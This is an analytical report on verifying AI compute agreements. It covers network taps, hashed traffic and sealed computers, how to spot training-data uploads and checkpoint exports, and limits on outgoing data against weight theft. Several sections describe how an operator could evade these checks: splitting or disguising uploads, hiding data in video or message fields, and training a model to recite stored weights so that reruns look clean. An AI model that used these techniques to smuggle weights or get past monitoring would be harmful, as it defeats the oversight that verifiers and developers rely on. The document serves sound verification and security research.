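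Cankaya's working paper argues that rival states can't both trust a device that contains complex chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any component, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to the paper, nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

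Alternatively, the verifier can build the tap and the operator can watch everything it sends. A splitter on the tap's outgoing fiber gives the operator a copy of every bit. The operator already has the original traffic, so it can compute the same hashes on its own computers and compare. If the tap adds a single byte, the two versions won't match. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* makes it a basic requirement that the device hash all traffic and send the verifier only the hashes.

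The operator may still suspect that the tap's transmission of the hashes carries a faint hidden signal, so it can add its own relay, which receives the hashes and retransmits them without it. The verifier may then worry that the relay is altering the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's device for comparison. The only parts that both sides must trust are simple optical ones. The most basic type of splitter is two glass fibers fused together so that light passes between them. It contains no electronics, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory.

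The sealed computers follow the same principle. The working paper proposes at least three separate systems, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They all receive the same data and release a verdict only if they agree. Arms-control researchers have built a similar system on a smaller scale, called CIVET. It analyzes radiation measurements of a nuclear warhead on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and gives the inspectors only a yes or no.

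A check can fail without any cheating, for example when a stray particle flips a bit in memory or software misjudges an unusual file. If the verifier treats every such fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but accepting every excuse would let an operator pass off cheating as a malfunction. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn how often it produces false alarms, and agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures for the cases that remain.

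The operator might also try to remove a few hashes before they reach the verifier. Cankaya suggests having the taps sign a running summary of all the hashes so far, which would not match the hashes received if any were missing. He leaves open where the verifier's receiving equipment should stand, who would guard the line to it, and how to power the taps securely.

Nobody has yet demonstrated the complete design in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues tested part of it in a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, less than a two-thousandth of the speed of one 100 Gb/s link. They attribute the low speed to the simulation rather than the design, because engineers have already built hashing circuits, traffic relays and optical splitters that work at full speed. Engineers would still have to combine these parts, and attackers should test the result. The hardware company Amodo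 reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

### Stock exchanges and wiretaps

Other industries already record high-speed network traffic that some people have a motive to hide. The exchange company Deutsche Börse used 60 Arista devices to tap, timestamp and store the traffic on its trading network in Frankfurt, according to Cankaya's working paper. European financial rules require timestamped records that can serve as evidence, and some traders would like to conceal what they did. Such devices handle 10 to 400 Gb/s per link, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle at a data center's edge.

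Another precedent is the American and European rules that require telephone and internet companies to be able to give the authorities access to a suspect's communications. One passive device for this purpose, made by Subsentio, operates at roughly 100 service providers in the United States. The US government has also required packet capture on its own networks. A 2021 memorandum required civilian agencies to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours at the highest level of its logging standard, until a less prescriptive policy replaced the memorandum in May 2026. At the example site, 72 hours of traffic would come to about 20 PB.

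These cases are reassuring about speed and reliability, but much less reassuring about resistance to tampering. Deutsche Börse owns the network it records, and the traders it watches don't control the building. At a declared site, the monitored party owns the building and the cables, and its government may be able to sabotage chips before anyone installs them. An exchange can turn to a regulator or a court if a trader interferes with the evidence, but no higher authority can force a state to allow access.

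Wiretaps also have a different aim, which is to give the authorities the content of a conversation. A verifier under an AI agreement is supposed to never receive that content. The closest match in security may be a German network card, the Infodas SDoT, which is approved for NATO information up to SECRET. But it protects one side's network with hardware that this side trusts. No comparable system for network traffic is in service between rivals that distrust each other's hardware, so the splitter design would still have to be shown to work.

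### The example site's normal traffic

To interpret these measurements, the verifier needs to know what the site's normal traffic looks like. Cankaya's estimate of 600 Gb/s going out, or 6.5 PB a day, starts from a block of 32 servers with eight GPUs each. DeepSeek reported that a server produces about 14,800 output tokens per second when generating answers and takes in about 73,700 tokens per second when reading prompts. Cankaya assigns 26 of the 32 servers to answers and six to prompts, roughly the proportion DeepSeek used.

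The 26 servers together generate the block's 385,000 tokens per second, or 96 MB/s of outgoing traffic at 250 bytes per token. The estimate assumes that the site sends each token in a separate message, so that users see the answer appear word by word, and that each message also contains an identification number, the time and the name of the model.

The six servers that read prompts in each block take in about 442,000 tokens per second, or 1.8 MB/s at four bytes per token. Across the site's 781 blocks, that is about 1.4 GB/s, or 120 TB a day. The site therefore sends out more than 50 times as much as it receives.

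Nearly all of this difference comes from the message format. Without the wrapper, the answers would be about 1.2 GB/s, slightly less than the prompts. If the operator put ten tokens in each message, as Cankaya and colleagues recommend for privacy, the outgoing traffic would fall from 600 to roughly 70 Gb/s even though the chips were doing the same work. A verifier who uses the outgoing volume to judge how busy the chips are would need to know the format and notice when it changes.

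The 120 TB figure includes only the prompt text. A byte counter on the cable would show more, because users' computers also send short acknowledgments of the packets they receive. If the site's answers travel in full-size packets and each pair triggers one 52-byte acknowledgment, the acknowledgments add about 1.3 GB/s and nearly double the incoming total. Attached photos or long documents would increase it further.

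The paper by Cankaya and colleagues gives a similar figure for outgoing traffic, 40 GB/s for 100,000 GPUs, or 640 Gb/s at the scale of the example site. Both estimates rely on DeepSeek's throughput and the same message format, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. A site that generates images might send a similar amount of data. In Cankaya's tests, a fast image model produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as the bare text of a language model, and the wrapper increases the size of each token by a similar factor.

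Cankaya describes his 600 Gb/s figure as the minimum traffic for a site whose chips are all busy serving users. Real sites also send backups, diagnostic logs, software updates and copies of models. He found no public data on how much traffic these add, so he included a hundredfold margin in his cost estimate.

The unknown mix of traffic affects how to interpret the measurements more than it affects the price of the taps. On the estimated baseline, 60 TB equals 13 minutes of outgoing answers but half a day of incoming prompts, so an upload of that size should be easy to see. If the real incoming traffic is also 100 times higher, 60 TB equals only about seven minutes of it. The parties would have to measure each site's normal traffic for some weeks before using it as a baseline, and the verifier would have to watch for an operator who inflates traffic during those weeks to hide later transfers.

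## Recognizing large dataset uploads

To spot a training dataset in incoming traffic, the verifier needs to know roughly how many bytes such datasets take up. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives four bytes per token as a rule of thumb for English text. The ratio varies with the language and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Neurograf v1* (2026) gives 4.85 bytes per token for a large Romanian corpus, so the rule can be off by about a fifth.

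DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), which is about 128 TB. The smaller Mellum2 was trained on 10.6 trillion tokens of web text, source code and mathematics (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8 TB collection of public domain and openly licensed text.

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, an organization that regularly publishes copies of billions of web pages. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists sizes of 396 TB for the raw pages, 93 TB for the same pages compressed, and 6.4 TB for the compressed text alone.

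The size of an image or video collection depends mostly on resolution and compression. The last two rows of the table are calculations that assume 200 kilobytes per image and 5 megabits per second of video, not known datasets. The right-hand column compares each size with the example site's estimated 120 TB of incoming prompts a day.

| Data | Size | Equivalent in incoming prompts |
|---|---|---|
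| Common Crawl, August 2026, text only, compressed | 6.4 TB | 1.3 hours |
| Common Pile | 8 TB | 1.6 hours |
| Mellum2 corpus | 42 TB | 8.5 hours |
| 15 trillion tokens of text | 60 TB | 12 hours |
| Common Crawl, August 2026, raw pages, compressed | 93 TB | 19 hours |
| DeepSeek-V4 corpus | 128 TB | 26 hours |
| One billion images | 200 TB | 40 hours |
| One million hours of video | 2.25 PB | 19 days |

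The meter measures the data as the operator sends it, which may be much smaller than the original. Ordinary compression programs shrink plain text to about a third of its size. The operator could also convert the text to tokens and send the token numbers. DeepSeek-V4's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 128,000, so each number fits into 17 bits, and the whole corpus would fit into 68 TB.

### Why a petabyte is too high a threshold

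If the agreement required an operator to explain any upload of more than a petabyte, the rule would cover a large video collection or about a year of compressed web crawls. It would not cover a single monthly crawl, even uncompressed. The larger crawl in Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) came to 515 TB. The rule would also miss every text corpus in the table, because a petabyte of clean text would be about 250 trillion tokens, nearly eight times the DeepSeek-V4 corpus.

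A 60 TB threshold would still be too high for the draft treaty's limits. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, and a common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per weight. A model with *N* weights then needs 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² FLOP. Setting this equal to 10²⁴ FLOP gives a model with 91 billion weights and a dataset of 1.8 trillion tokens, or 7.3 TB. For 10²² FLOP, where the treaty's approval requirement begins, the dataset is only 0.73 TB, which a 100 Gb/s link can carry in about a minute.

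Developers often use far more than 20 tokens per weight, because a small model trained on more tokens is cheaper to run. Training a model of just 11 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take 10²⁴ FLOP. A forbidden run might therefore need 7 TB of text at 20 tokens per weight or 60 TB at this higher ratio, and less if the operator trains on the same text several times.

Language datasets are also growing, by a factor of 3.7 a year according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a 60 TB corpus would pass a petabyte in a little over two years. That growth may not last, since Epoch AI estimates that the largest public datasets are only about ten times larger than those used for the largest models. Even if it did, it wouldn't fix the petabyte rule, because the smallest dataset sufficient for a forbidden run would stay the same size.

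A better rule might require the operator to declare uploads from any one source that total more than about 0.5 TB over 30 days, with the verifier checking only a random selection of them. Using a 30-day total would stop the operator from avoiding the rule by sending a little each day. Nobody has published how many ordinary uploads would exceed such a limit at a large site, so the parties would have to measure this before choosing a number.

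### How an upload differs from ordinary prompts

Incoming traffic is easier to watch than outgoing traffic because the example site receives much less than it sends. Prompts average about 11 Gb/s. Uploading 60 TB over a 100 Gb/s link would increase incoming traffic tenfold for 80 minutes, which would be easy to notice. If the operator spreads the upload over 30 days, it adds 2 TB a day, less than 2 percent of normal incoming traffic, and a byte counter would probably not reveal it.

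Flow records might reveal a large dataset upload, because they would show one address sending 2 TB every day. A million chatbot prompts of four kilobytes each total only 4 GB. Outbound traffic also helps distinguish the two, because the site sends far more than it receives when people use the chatbot, but sends little except acknowledgments in return for a dataset, about 1 TB for an upload of 60 TB.

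The source address can help too, for example if it belongs to a known supplier of training data. But the same data is often available from several places. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, has a copy of Common Crawl's monthly archives. An operator could also hide the origin by first copying the data to a rented server.

A careful operator could hide all these signs by dividing the dataset among many servers, sending it slowly, and returning meaningless data to make the traffic look balanced. The operator could also disguise the dataset as millions of chatbot prompts sent through the company's usual edge locations. The verifier would have to open a sample of the prompts and check whether the site had really answered them. This check might still be inconclusive, because real customers also submit long documents and ask for one-word answers.

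### Does a large upload mean training?

Suppose the site receives 100 innocent uploads a year that are each larger than 50 TB, and the verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the operator will also upload one forbidden dataset of that size during the year. Any particular upload of that size then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the forbidden one. Both figures are invented, but if large uploads are common, size alone is very weak evidence that an upload is forbidden.

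To infer a violation from a large upload, the verifier has to assume that the data is suitable for training, that someone will train on it at this site, and that the agreement forbids the run. The first assumption is often wrong. Customers upload video archives and medical scans, companies back up their databases, and laboratories store measurements from telescopes or gene sequencers. Operators also have to upload a new model's weights before they can offer it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights take up 1.6 TB at one byte each.

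Even ideal training data may have another use. Many chatbots search a collection of documents, called a retrieval database, before answering a question, and this database could contain the same web pages as a training corpus. Researchers also keep copies of web text for many kinds of study. Purdue University's computing center lists 6.5 TB of text from Common Crawl's January 2026 crawl in its dataset catalog (Purdue RCAC, 2026). This text is excellent for training, but a meter at the university would have recorded the same 6.5 TB coming in whatever the researchers did with it.

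The format of an upload sometimes reveals its purpose. Before training, developers convert text to tokens and cut it into sequences of equal length, often 1,024 to 4,096 tokens according to Avesani and colleagues. A search system doesn't need text in that form, so finding it at a site that supposedly does only inference would be suspicious. However, the operator can easily avoid detection by this method by uploading ordinary documents and converting them on site.

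If the operator has declared that the site does only inference, any training there contradicts the declaration. At a site with approved training runs, it is harder to notice an undeclared run that reuses the data from an approved one.

### Training without a visible upload

Concluding that no training is taking place because the meters record little traffic would be a worse mistake. The data may have arrived before the meters were installed. DeepSeek built its V4 corpus on the data it had used for V3, and other developers have good reason to reuse data they have spent years cleaning. Someone may also carry the data in, as Chinese engineers reportedly did in 2025 when they flew hard drives to Malaysia.

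Inspectors could ask for an inventory of all stored data when monitoring begins, but 60 TB is easy to overlook. The hash checks described earlier make the search harder because they require the operator to keep the original traffic. A year of the example site's outgoing traffic is about 2,400 PB, and 60 TB is 0.0025 percent of that.

Some of an inference site's normal traffic could also become training data without crossing the boundary again. On Cankaya's figures, the example site generates about 26 trillion tokens a day, so it takes 14 hours to generate as many tokens as a 60 TB corpus contains. It also receives about 30 trillion tokens a day in prompts, although many of these repeat earlier parts of the same conversation.

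Generated text can be useful for training. Mellum2's developers included synthetic code and reported that it can complement real code, particularly in smaller models. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a corpus of 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all machine-translated from the same 155 million English documents. If the originals are about as long as an average translation, roughly half a terabyte of English became 19 TB of training text. But generated text probably can't fully replace real text. DeepSeek removed batches of automatically generated pages from its web data because training on such text can cause model collapse, a gradual loss of quality and variety.

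Reinforcement learning needs even less incoming data. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A million tasks of two kilobytes each would be 2 GB, which a 100 Gb/s link carries in a fraction of a second. The operator would normally start from an existing model, which an inference site already has. Cankaya's working paper does not settle how much covert reinforcement learning would matter under an agreement, but no plausible upload threshold would detect it.

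Low traffic readings are more informative at a new site where inspectors have checked that the storage was empty. If nobody has brought in drives, the readings can show that the operator is unlikely to be training a model from scratch on a standard text corpus. They are still weak evidence against training on generated text or with reinforcement learning.

For those cases the verifier needs evidence from inside the site. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what the chips have done and the verifier checks parts of it, for example by rerunning some of the work. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation. At the example site, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 GPU-hours, and the site has 144 million available in a 30-day month. To rule out a single run, the accounts would have to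 be accurate to within 0.5 percent, which seems very demanding.

Taps on the storage network would help with data that arrived before the meters were installed. They could record which datasets the chips read, so a corpus that the operator had never declared would appear in the records when training began, even if it had been on the disks for years. Cankaya estimates that the taps would cost about 0.3 to 0.5 percent as much as the data center.

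### What an operator could declare

Dataset catalogs already contain much of what a verifier would want to know. For its copy of Common Crawl, Purdue RCAC lists the source, download date, format, size, number of files and terms of use. Other public descriptions are too vague for verification. NVIDIA gives the size of the training data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as "More than 10 Trillion Tokens", but DeepSeek used 33 trillion.

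An upload declaration should give exact sizes in bytes, because token counts depend on the tokenizer. It should also list the data's type and purpose, the expected dates, any compression or encryption, and where the site will store the data. The operator should compute a hash of every file before the transfer begins and include the hashes in the declaration.

Cankaya's working paper gives a similar obligation as an example of a possible rule: developers would register hashes of their checkpoints and training data with at least one independent body. If a dataset declared for one purpose later turned up in a training run, its hash would match the registered one, unless the operator had altered the files.

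Small customers could not reasonably declare every folder they upload, so the operator would have to do it for them, at least for the larger transfers. Some customers will refuse to say what their files contain, in which case the operator could declare the contents as unknown and accept a higher chance of inspection.

### A 2 PB video archive

Suppose the operator of the example site declares that a television company will send its archive over ten days. The declaration might look like this:

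| Item | Declaration | How the verifier could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The television company's storage provider | Flow records and the customer's contract |
| Size | 2 PB in 890,000 files, each about an hour long | Byte count at the meter |
| Dates | Ten days, at an average of 18.5 Gb/s | Flow records |
| Type | Compressed video at 5 megabits per second | Opening randomly chosen files |
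| Purpose | Storage and automatic captions | Storage taps and compute accounting |
| Hashes | One per file | Hashing the chosen files again |

The archive adds 200 TB a day to the usual 120 TB, raising incoming traffic to about 2.7 times its normal level. An increase of that size would be alarming without a declaration, which lets the verifier check that the extra traffic comes from the right address and stops after ten days.

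The byte count can't rule out a text corpus hidden in the upload. Each full-size packet carries about 1,460 bytes of content and 40 bytes of headers (addressing and control information), so 2 PB of files becomes about 2.055 PB on the cable. The extra 55 TB is nearly the size of a 15-trillion-token text corpus. A tap that reads the headers can subtract them, but the operator could still keep the total correct by replacing 60 TB of the promised video with text.

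Random checks are much better at finding such a substitution. The verifier picks hashes at random from the transfer, and the sealed computers check the complete file each hash belongs to and try to play it. If 60 TB of the 2 PB is text, each check has a 3 percent chance of finding some, and 99 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false file. For a 7.3 TB corpus, the verifier would need about 820 checks for the same chance. At 2.25 GB per file, that is less than 2 TB of video, which an automated system could manage.

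An operator might hide the text inside videos that still play normally, for example in parts of the file that the player ignores or in tiny changes to the picture. The sealed computers can look for unused parts of a file, but well-hidden changes to the picture are harder to detect. Cankaya lists uploaded images, video and audio among the ways an operator could smuggle in instructions for a secret computation. A whole text corpus would need far more space than such instructions, but a 2 PB archive has a lot of room.

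Even if the verifier confirms that every file is a genuine video, it could still be wrong about the archive's purpose, because the operator might use it to train a video model. Storage taps might not distinguish captioning from training, since captioning and a single pass of training both require the chips to read every file once. The verifier could have the sealed computers caption a few of the files again and compare the results, then estimate how much chip time captioning the whole archive should have taken. If 694,000 GPU-hours in the site's accounts were still unexplained, that would be enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

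## Recognizing the export of model checkpoints

A checkpoint export is harder to notice than a dataset upload. A trained model is much smaller than its training data (1.6 TB compared with 128 TB for DeepSeek-V4-Pro), and the export is outbound, the direction in which the example site's traffic is heavier.

### Weights, training checkpoints and adapters

The size of a model file is the number of weights (usually called parameters) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Two bytes per parameter is common, and developers often round the numbers to one byte to save memory. DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts the model's gradient at 1.342 TB at two bytes per parameter. The weights take up the same space in that format, and 671 GB at one byte per parameter.

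The weights are enough to run a model, but resuming its training also requires the optimizer state, which commonly contains a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages based on its past gradients. At four bytes each, these three values take 12 bytes per parameter, six times as much as the two-byte weights.

The industry group MLCommons added checkpoints to version 2.0 of MLPerf Storage, its benchmark for storage systems. It modeled the first three sizes in the table on Meta's Llama 3 models and extrapolated the fourth. The second column is the number of parameters times two bytes.

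| Parameters | Weights at two bytes | Full training checkpoint | Time to send the full checkpoint at 100 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 105 GB | 8 seconds |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 912 GB | 73 seconds |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 5.29 TB | 7 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 15 TB | 20 minutes |

In the largest of these checkpoints, the optimizer state accounts for 13.2 of the 15 TB. Slides from OpenSFS (2026) list 18 TB for the same benchmark model, and Lockwood's rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter gives 16 TB. StorageReview's *Scaling AI Checkpoints* tested a simulated checkpoint of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model that was only 1,636 GB, less than a third of the MLPerf figure, although it also included optimizer states. So a verifier can't identify a file from its size alone. A transfer of 1.6 TB could be that training checkpoint or the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

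A full training checkpoint leaving a site that supposedly does only inference is strong evidence of a violation, because it includes the optimizer state, which isn't needed to run a model. But an operator who expects an inspection can export only the weights, which are enough to continue training elsewhere, though less efficiently.

An adapter is a small file that changes the behavior of a model the recipient already has. The best-known method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each adapted *d* × *k* weight matrix unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one *d* × *r* and the other *r* × *k*. For each such matrix, the file holds *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRA adapters with *r* = 16. For a square matrix with 16,384 rows, a typical width for the 405-billion-parameter model, that means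 about 524,000 numbers instead of 268 million, or 512 times fewer. If every matrix shrank by the same factor, the adapter for the whole model would be about 1.6 GB, which a 100 Gb/s link carries in an eighth of a second.

An operator could download a public model, tune it at the declared site, and send only the adapter to an undeclared site that has the same model. The operator could also send a difference file, which lists how much each weight changed between two versions. This file is as large as the model if training changed every weight, and smaller if it changed only some. A 1.6 GB adapter can't hold everything that a large training run might put into 810 GB of weights, but it may be enough for a narrow skill.

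### One terabyte in a day's traffic

A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 TB, which is 0.015 percent of the example site's 6.5 PB of daily traffic, or 13 seconds of ordinary traffic. The number of people using a chatbot changes by more than 0.015 percent from one minute to the next.

Most of the 6.5 PB is the wrapper around each token. The estimate for the example site uses 250 bytes per token, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider two bytes a reasonable compression for a model's replies. At two bytes per token, the site would send about 52 TB a day, and the 1 TB file would be about 2 percent of that. Demand probably still varies by more than 2 percent between a Monday and a Sunday, so the total would remain weak evidence of an export.

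The compact format is much more useful when the verifier also counts how much each customer receives. One terabyte holds 4 billion tokens in the bulky format, at 250 bytes each, or 500 billion in the compact one, at two bytes each. At $2 per million tokens, the price Cankaya uses to estimate a site's revenue, a customer would pay $8,000 for the terabyte in the bulky format and $1 million in the compact one. Plenty of companies might spend $8,000 on a chatbot in a day, but a $1 million bill would stand out, and the verifier could ask to see the contract and the prompts. Splitting the file among a million accounts gives each 1 MB. That is 4,000 tokens in the bulky format, an ordinary day's use, but 500,000 in the compact one, as much text as several novels.

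A strict format also leaves less room to hide data inside genuine replies. Cankaya warns that unverifiable fields in the wrapper could carry hidden data. The example site sends about 26 trillion of these messages a day, so one hidden bit in every third message would add up to more than 1 TB a day. An agreement could ban unnecessary fields or have the tap fill them in. These rules, together with an account for each destination, would do more to reveal an export than any alarm on the site's total traffic.

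When replies pass through the company's edge locations, the meter at the data center can't measure each customer's traffic separately. The operator would therefore have to record each customer's traffic at the edge and let the verifier check some of those records.

An operator who isn't hiding anything sends a checkpoint as a long stream of full-size packets to one address and receives little except acknowledgments in return. Several transfers of exactly the same size to different addresses suggest that a company is updating the sites that serve its model, while 15 TB every hour suggests backups of a training run. The verifier can also compare outgoing models with incoming ones. An inference site has to receive a model before serving it, so a model that leaves with no recorded arrival was probably made there, unless it came in on a drive or before the meters were installed.

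### Limits on outgoing data as a defense against theft

AI companies have their own reason to watch for outgoing models, because a thief who copies the weights gets the result of an expensive training run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, defines five levels of security and lists ways an attacker could steal a model.

The large size of model weights helps the defender. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) suggested capping the total data that inference servers send out. A low enough cap would stop an attacker with complete control of the servers from getting the weights out, while still letting the servers answer customers. Even if such a cap proved impractical, he thought, the attacker would need a large share of the outgoing bandwidth, which might be a serious obstacle.

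The amount of data that leaves a data center limits how much an attacker can steal. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues give the example of a data center that sends out 10 GB, from which no attack can steal more than 10 GB. A message of *n* bits can have at most 2^*n* different values, so if a file consists of *m* random bits that the recipient knows nothing about, receiving *n* bits gives the recipient at best a 2^(*n* − *m*) chance of reconstructing it. Compression lowers the number of bits a model needs, so a defender has to compare the limit with the size of the smallest useful version of the model, not the size of the file on disk.

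The developer Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025 along with its model Claude Opus 4. Its report *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures. These controls restrict how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, and security systems can block a connection if its traffic looks unusual. Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough over time that stealing a model before anyone notices would be very difficult. It also found that it had to learn how data was leaving its systems in order to set the limits up. This is the company's own account, and it explains the purpose of the limits but not how strict they are.

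A more recent proposal, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), would enforce the limit in hardware. It contains draft requirements for RAND's highest security level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. The weights would stay in isolated areas with a fixed maximum rate for outgoing data, so the limit would hold even if nobody detected an attempt to export them. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted storage media. To save bandwidth, the operator could remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the area.

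The draft assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and it calls for other controls where this isn't true. It isn't true at the example site, which sends out 6,500 times the size of a 1 TB model every day. The compact format would only reduce that to 52 times. The draft is designed for a company that develops models and uses them internally, where people may need only a summary of an experiment. A site that serves the public can't block every transfer as large as a model without shutting down its business.

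### Checking that prompts explain the replies

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for sites that have to send out a lot of text to reduce how much data an attacker can hide in it. In the paper's scenario, an attacker has taken over the inference servers and alters chatbot replies so that an accomplice can extract the model's weights from them. To detect this, the company logs every prompt and reply, along with the seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices of tokens. A separate server then reruns a random sample of the logged prompts.

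Rerunning the model with the same prompt and seed should produce nearly the same tokens. Rounding differences occasionally change one, so the checking server estimates how likely each token would be in an honest run and flags those that are too improbable. To avoid being flagged, an attacker can choose only among tokens that rounding could plausibly have produced, and at most positions there is only one.

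In a test on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5 percent of the traffic could carry hidden data undetected, with a false-positive rate below 1 percent. Stealing a 1 TB model through 1 TB of traffic a day would therefore take more than 200 days instead of about one. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that a model stolen over months or years may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. That is less reassuring for an AI agreement, since an outdated model can still exceed the agreed limits.

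The method also protects less at a busier site. If the 0.5 percent result held for the example site's model, 260 GB of the 52 TB sent each day could be hidden data. At that rate, a 1 TB model could leave undetected in about four days, and a 1.6 GB adapter in nine minutes. The method would have to reduce the hidden share to about 0.01 percent to make exporting the full model take 200 days. The experiments covered models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the result would be better or worse for a much larger model.

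### When the operator is the one exporting

All of these defenses were designed for an owner who wants to keep the weights from leaving. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excludes attacks by nation-states and by employees with lasting access to the systems that process its weights. An operator who breaks an AI agreement has that access and perhaps a government's support. The operator also owns the building, writes the software, keeps the logs and can order the staff to help.

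The method for checking replies has the same problem, because it assumes that the attacker can't get at the hardware, that the logs are tamper-evident and that the checking server is honest. A verifier could use the tap's hashes in place of the logs and the sealed computers in place of the checking server. The operator's freedom to choose the model is harder to compensate for. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues exclude the case in which a model reveals weights as part of its intended behavior. An operator could train a model to recite stored data in response to certain prompts and then declare that model. The sealed computers would produce the same answers when they reran the prompts, so the verifier would find nothing wrong. A model can store only a limited amount of data this way, but an adapter for another model might fit.

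The two situations also call for different responses. A company that suspects theft can cut the connection at once, and a false alarm interrupts service for a few minutes. A verifier can hardly switch off a data center in another country over every odd meter reading, so it will usually have to ask for an explanation while the transfer continues.

However, evidence found later is more useful against an operator than against a thief, who may be out of reach by then. The operator still has a data center, a license and customers to lose. Because the verifier keeps the hashes, someone who checks March traffic in October could still find an export that went unnoticed at the time. The risk of later discovery can deter an operator who wants to keep the benefits of the agreement, even though discovery can't bring the model back.

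Most operators also want to protect their models from theft, so they may install some of the equipment anyway. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect work on weight security and verification to benefit each other. A company that limits outgoing data already knows which systems send large files and where they send them, and this is much of what a verifier would ask it to declare.

### Deployment, backups and public releases

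Companies have good reasons to move models between sites. If a developer serves a 1 TB model from 20 declared sites, each new version means 20 TB of exports. Training sites also make backups. MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips training a trillion-parameter model should save a checkpoint every 1.5 minutes, because some part of such a large cluster fails many times a day. These checkpoints total more than 14 PB a day, which normally stays on the internal network. If the operator copied one checkpoint an hour to a second site, the external links would carry 360 TB a day.

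RAND warns that companies lose track of extra copies of their models, such as checkpoints left over from training or a researcher's temporary copy. An undeclared checkpoint in a nightly backup may therefore be an honest mistake. For a public release, the operator may upload the model only once, to a host such as Hugging Face, and anyone can then download it. So if the agreement restricts which models a company may publish, the model has to be checked before the upload.

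A declaration could distinguish these exports from forbidden ones if the agreement also had a registry of permitted models. No such registry exists, but the hashing methods described earlier suggest how it could work:

1. After a permitted training run, the operator registers the model, with the number of parameters, the bytes per parameter, a hash of every file and a reference to the run that produced it.
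2. Before an export, the operator declares which registered files it will send, to which site, over which link and on what date.
3. The sealed computers check the operator's copy of the files against both the tap's hashes and the registry.
4. The meter at the receiving site confirms that the same amount of data arrived.

This check can cover the entire export instead of a random sample, because computers that hash 1 GB per second would need only 17 minutes for a 1 TB model.

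The hashes can also cause trouble for honest operators. If a company converts a model from two bytes per parameter to one, the new files have entirely different hashes. The company would have to register the new version, or the sealed computers would have to repeat the conversion. The registry should also include adapters, each with a reference to its base model. Some services let customers tune thousands of adapters, so the operator might submit those as a daily list.

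A matching hash shows that the file is the one in the registry. It doesn't show that the training run was legal, so the registration is only as reliable as the compute accounting behind it. An undeclared export has nothing to match, so if a transfer looked suspicious, the verifier would have the sealed computers open some of the groups, check whether they contain weights, and compare any weights with those of registered models. A slightly altered copy of a permitted model would have a different hash, but its weights would still be close to the original's.

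### Passing on a model's abilities without its weights

An undeclared site can also benefit from a model at the declared site without receiving its weights. In distillation, someone sends many prompts to a model and trains another model to imitate the replies. RAND lists this among the ways to steal a model's capabilities, and for the same reason the SL5 draft treats a model's outputs as assets that need protection. RAND also asked experts whether an attacker could calculate the weights from enough replies, and their answers ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Researchers have recovered one part of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, through ordinary customer access.

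Suppose an undeclared site buys a million replies of 1,000 tokens each. The example site generates that billion tokens, or 4 GB of plain text, in about three seconds, and they would cost $2,000 at the price used above. The sealed computers would confirm that every reply is genuine, because the declared model wrote it. Using the replies to train an existing model with 91 billion parameters would take about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one-eighteenth of the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues begins to require approval. Neither the meter nor the limit on training would prevent the undeclared site from buying the replies and training on them.

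The verifier might notice a customer who buys unusually many replies on systematically chosen subjects. But a buyer can use many accounts, and legitimate companies also buy replies in bulk to sort documents or test software. An agreement could require operators to identify their largest customers, which would at least make distillation with trillions of tokens harder to hide.

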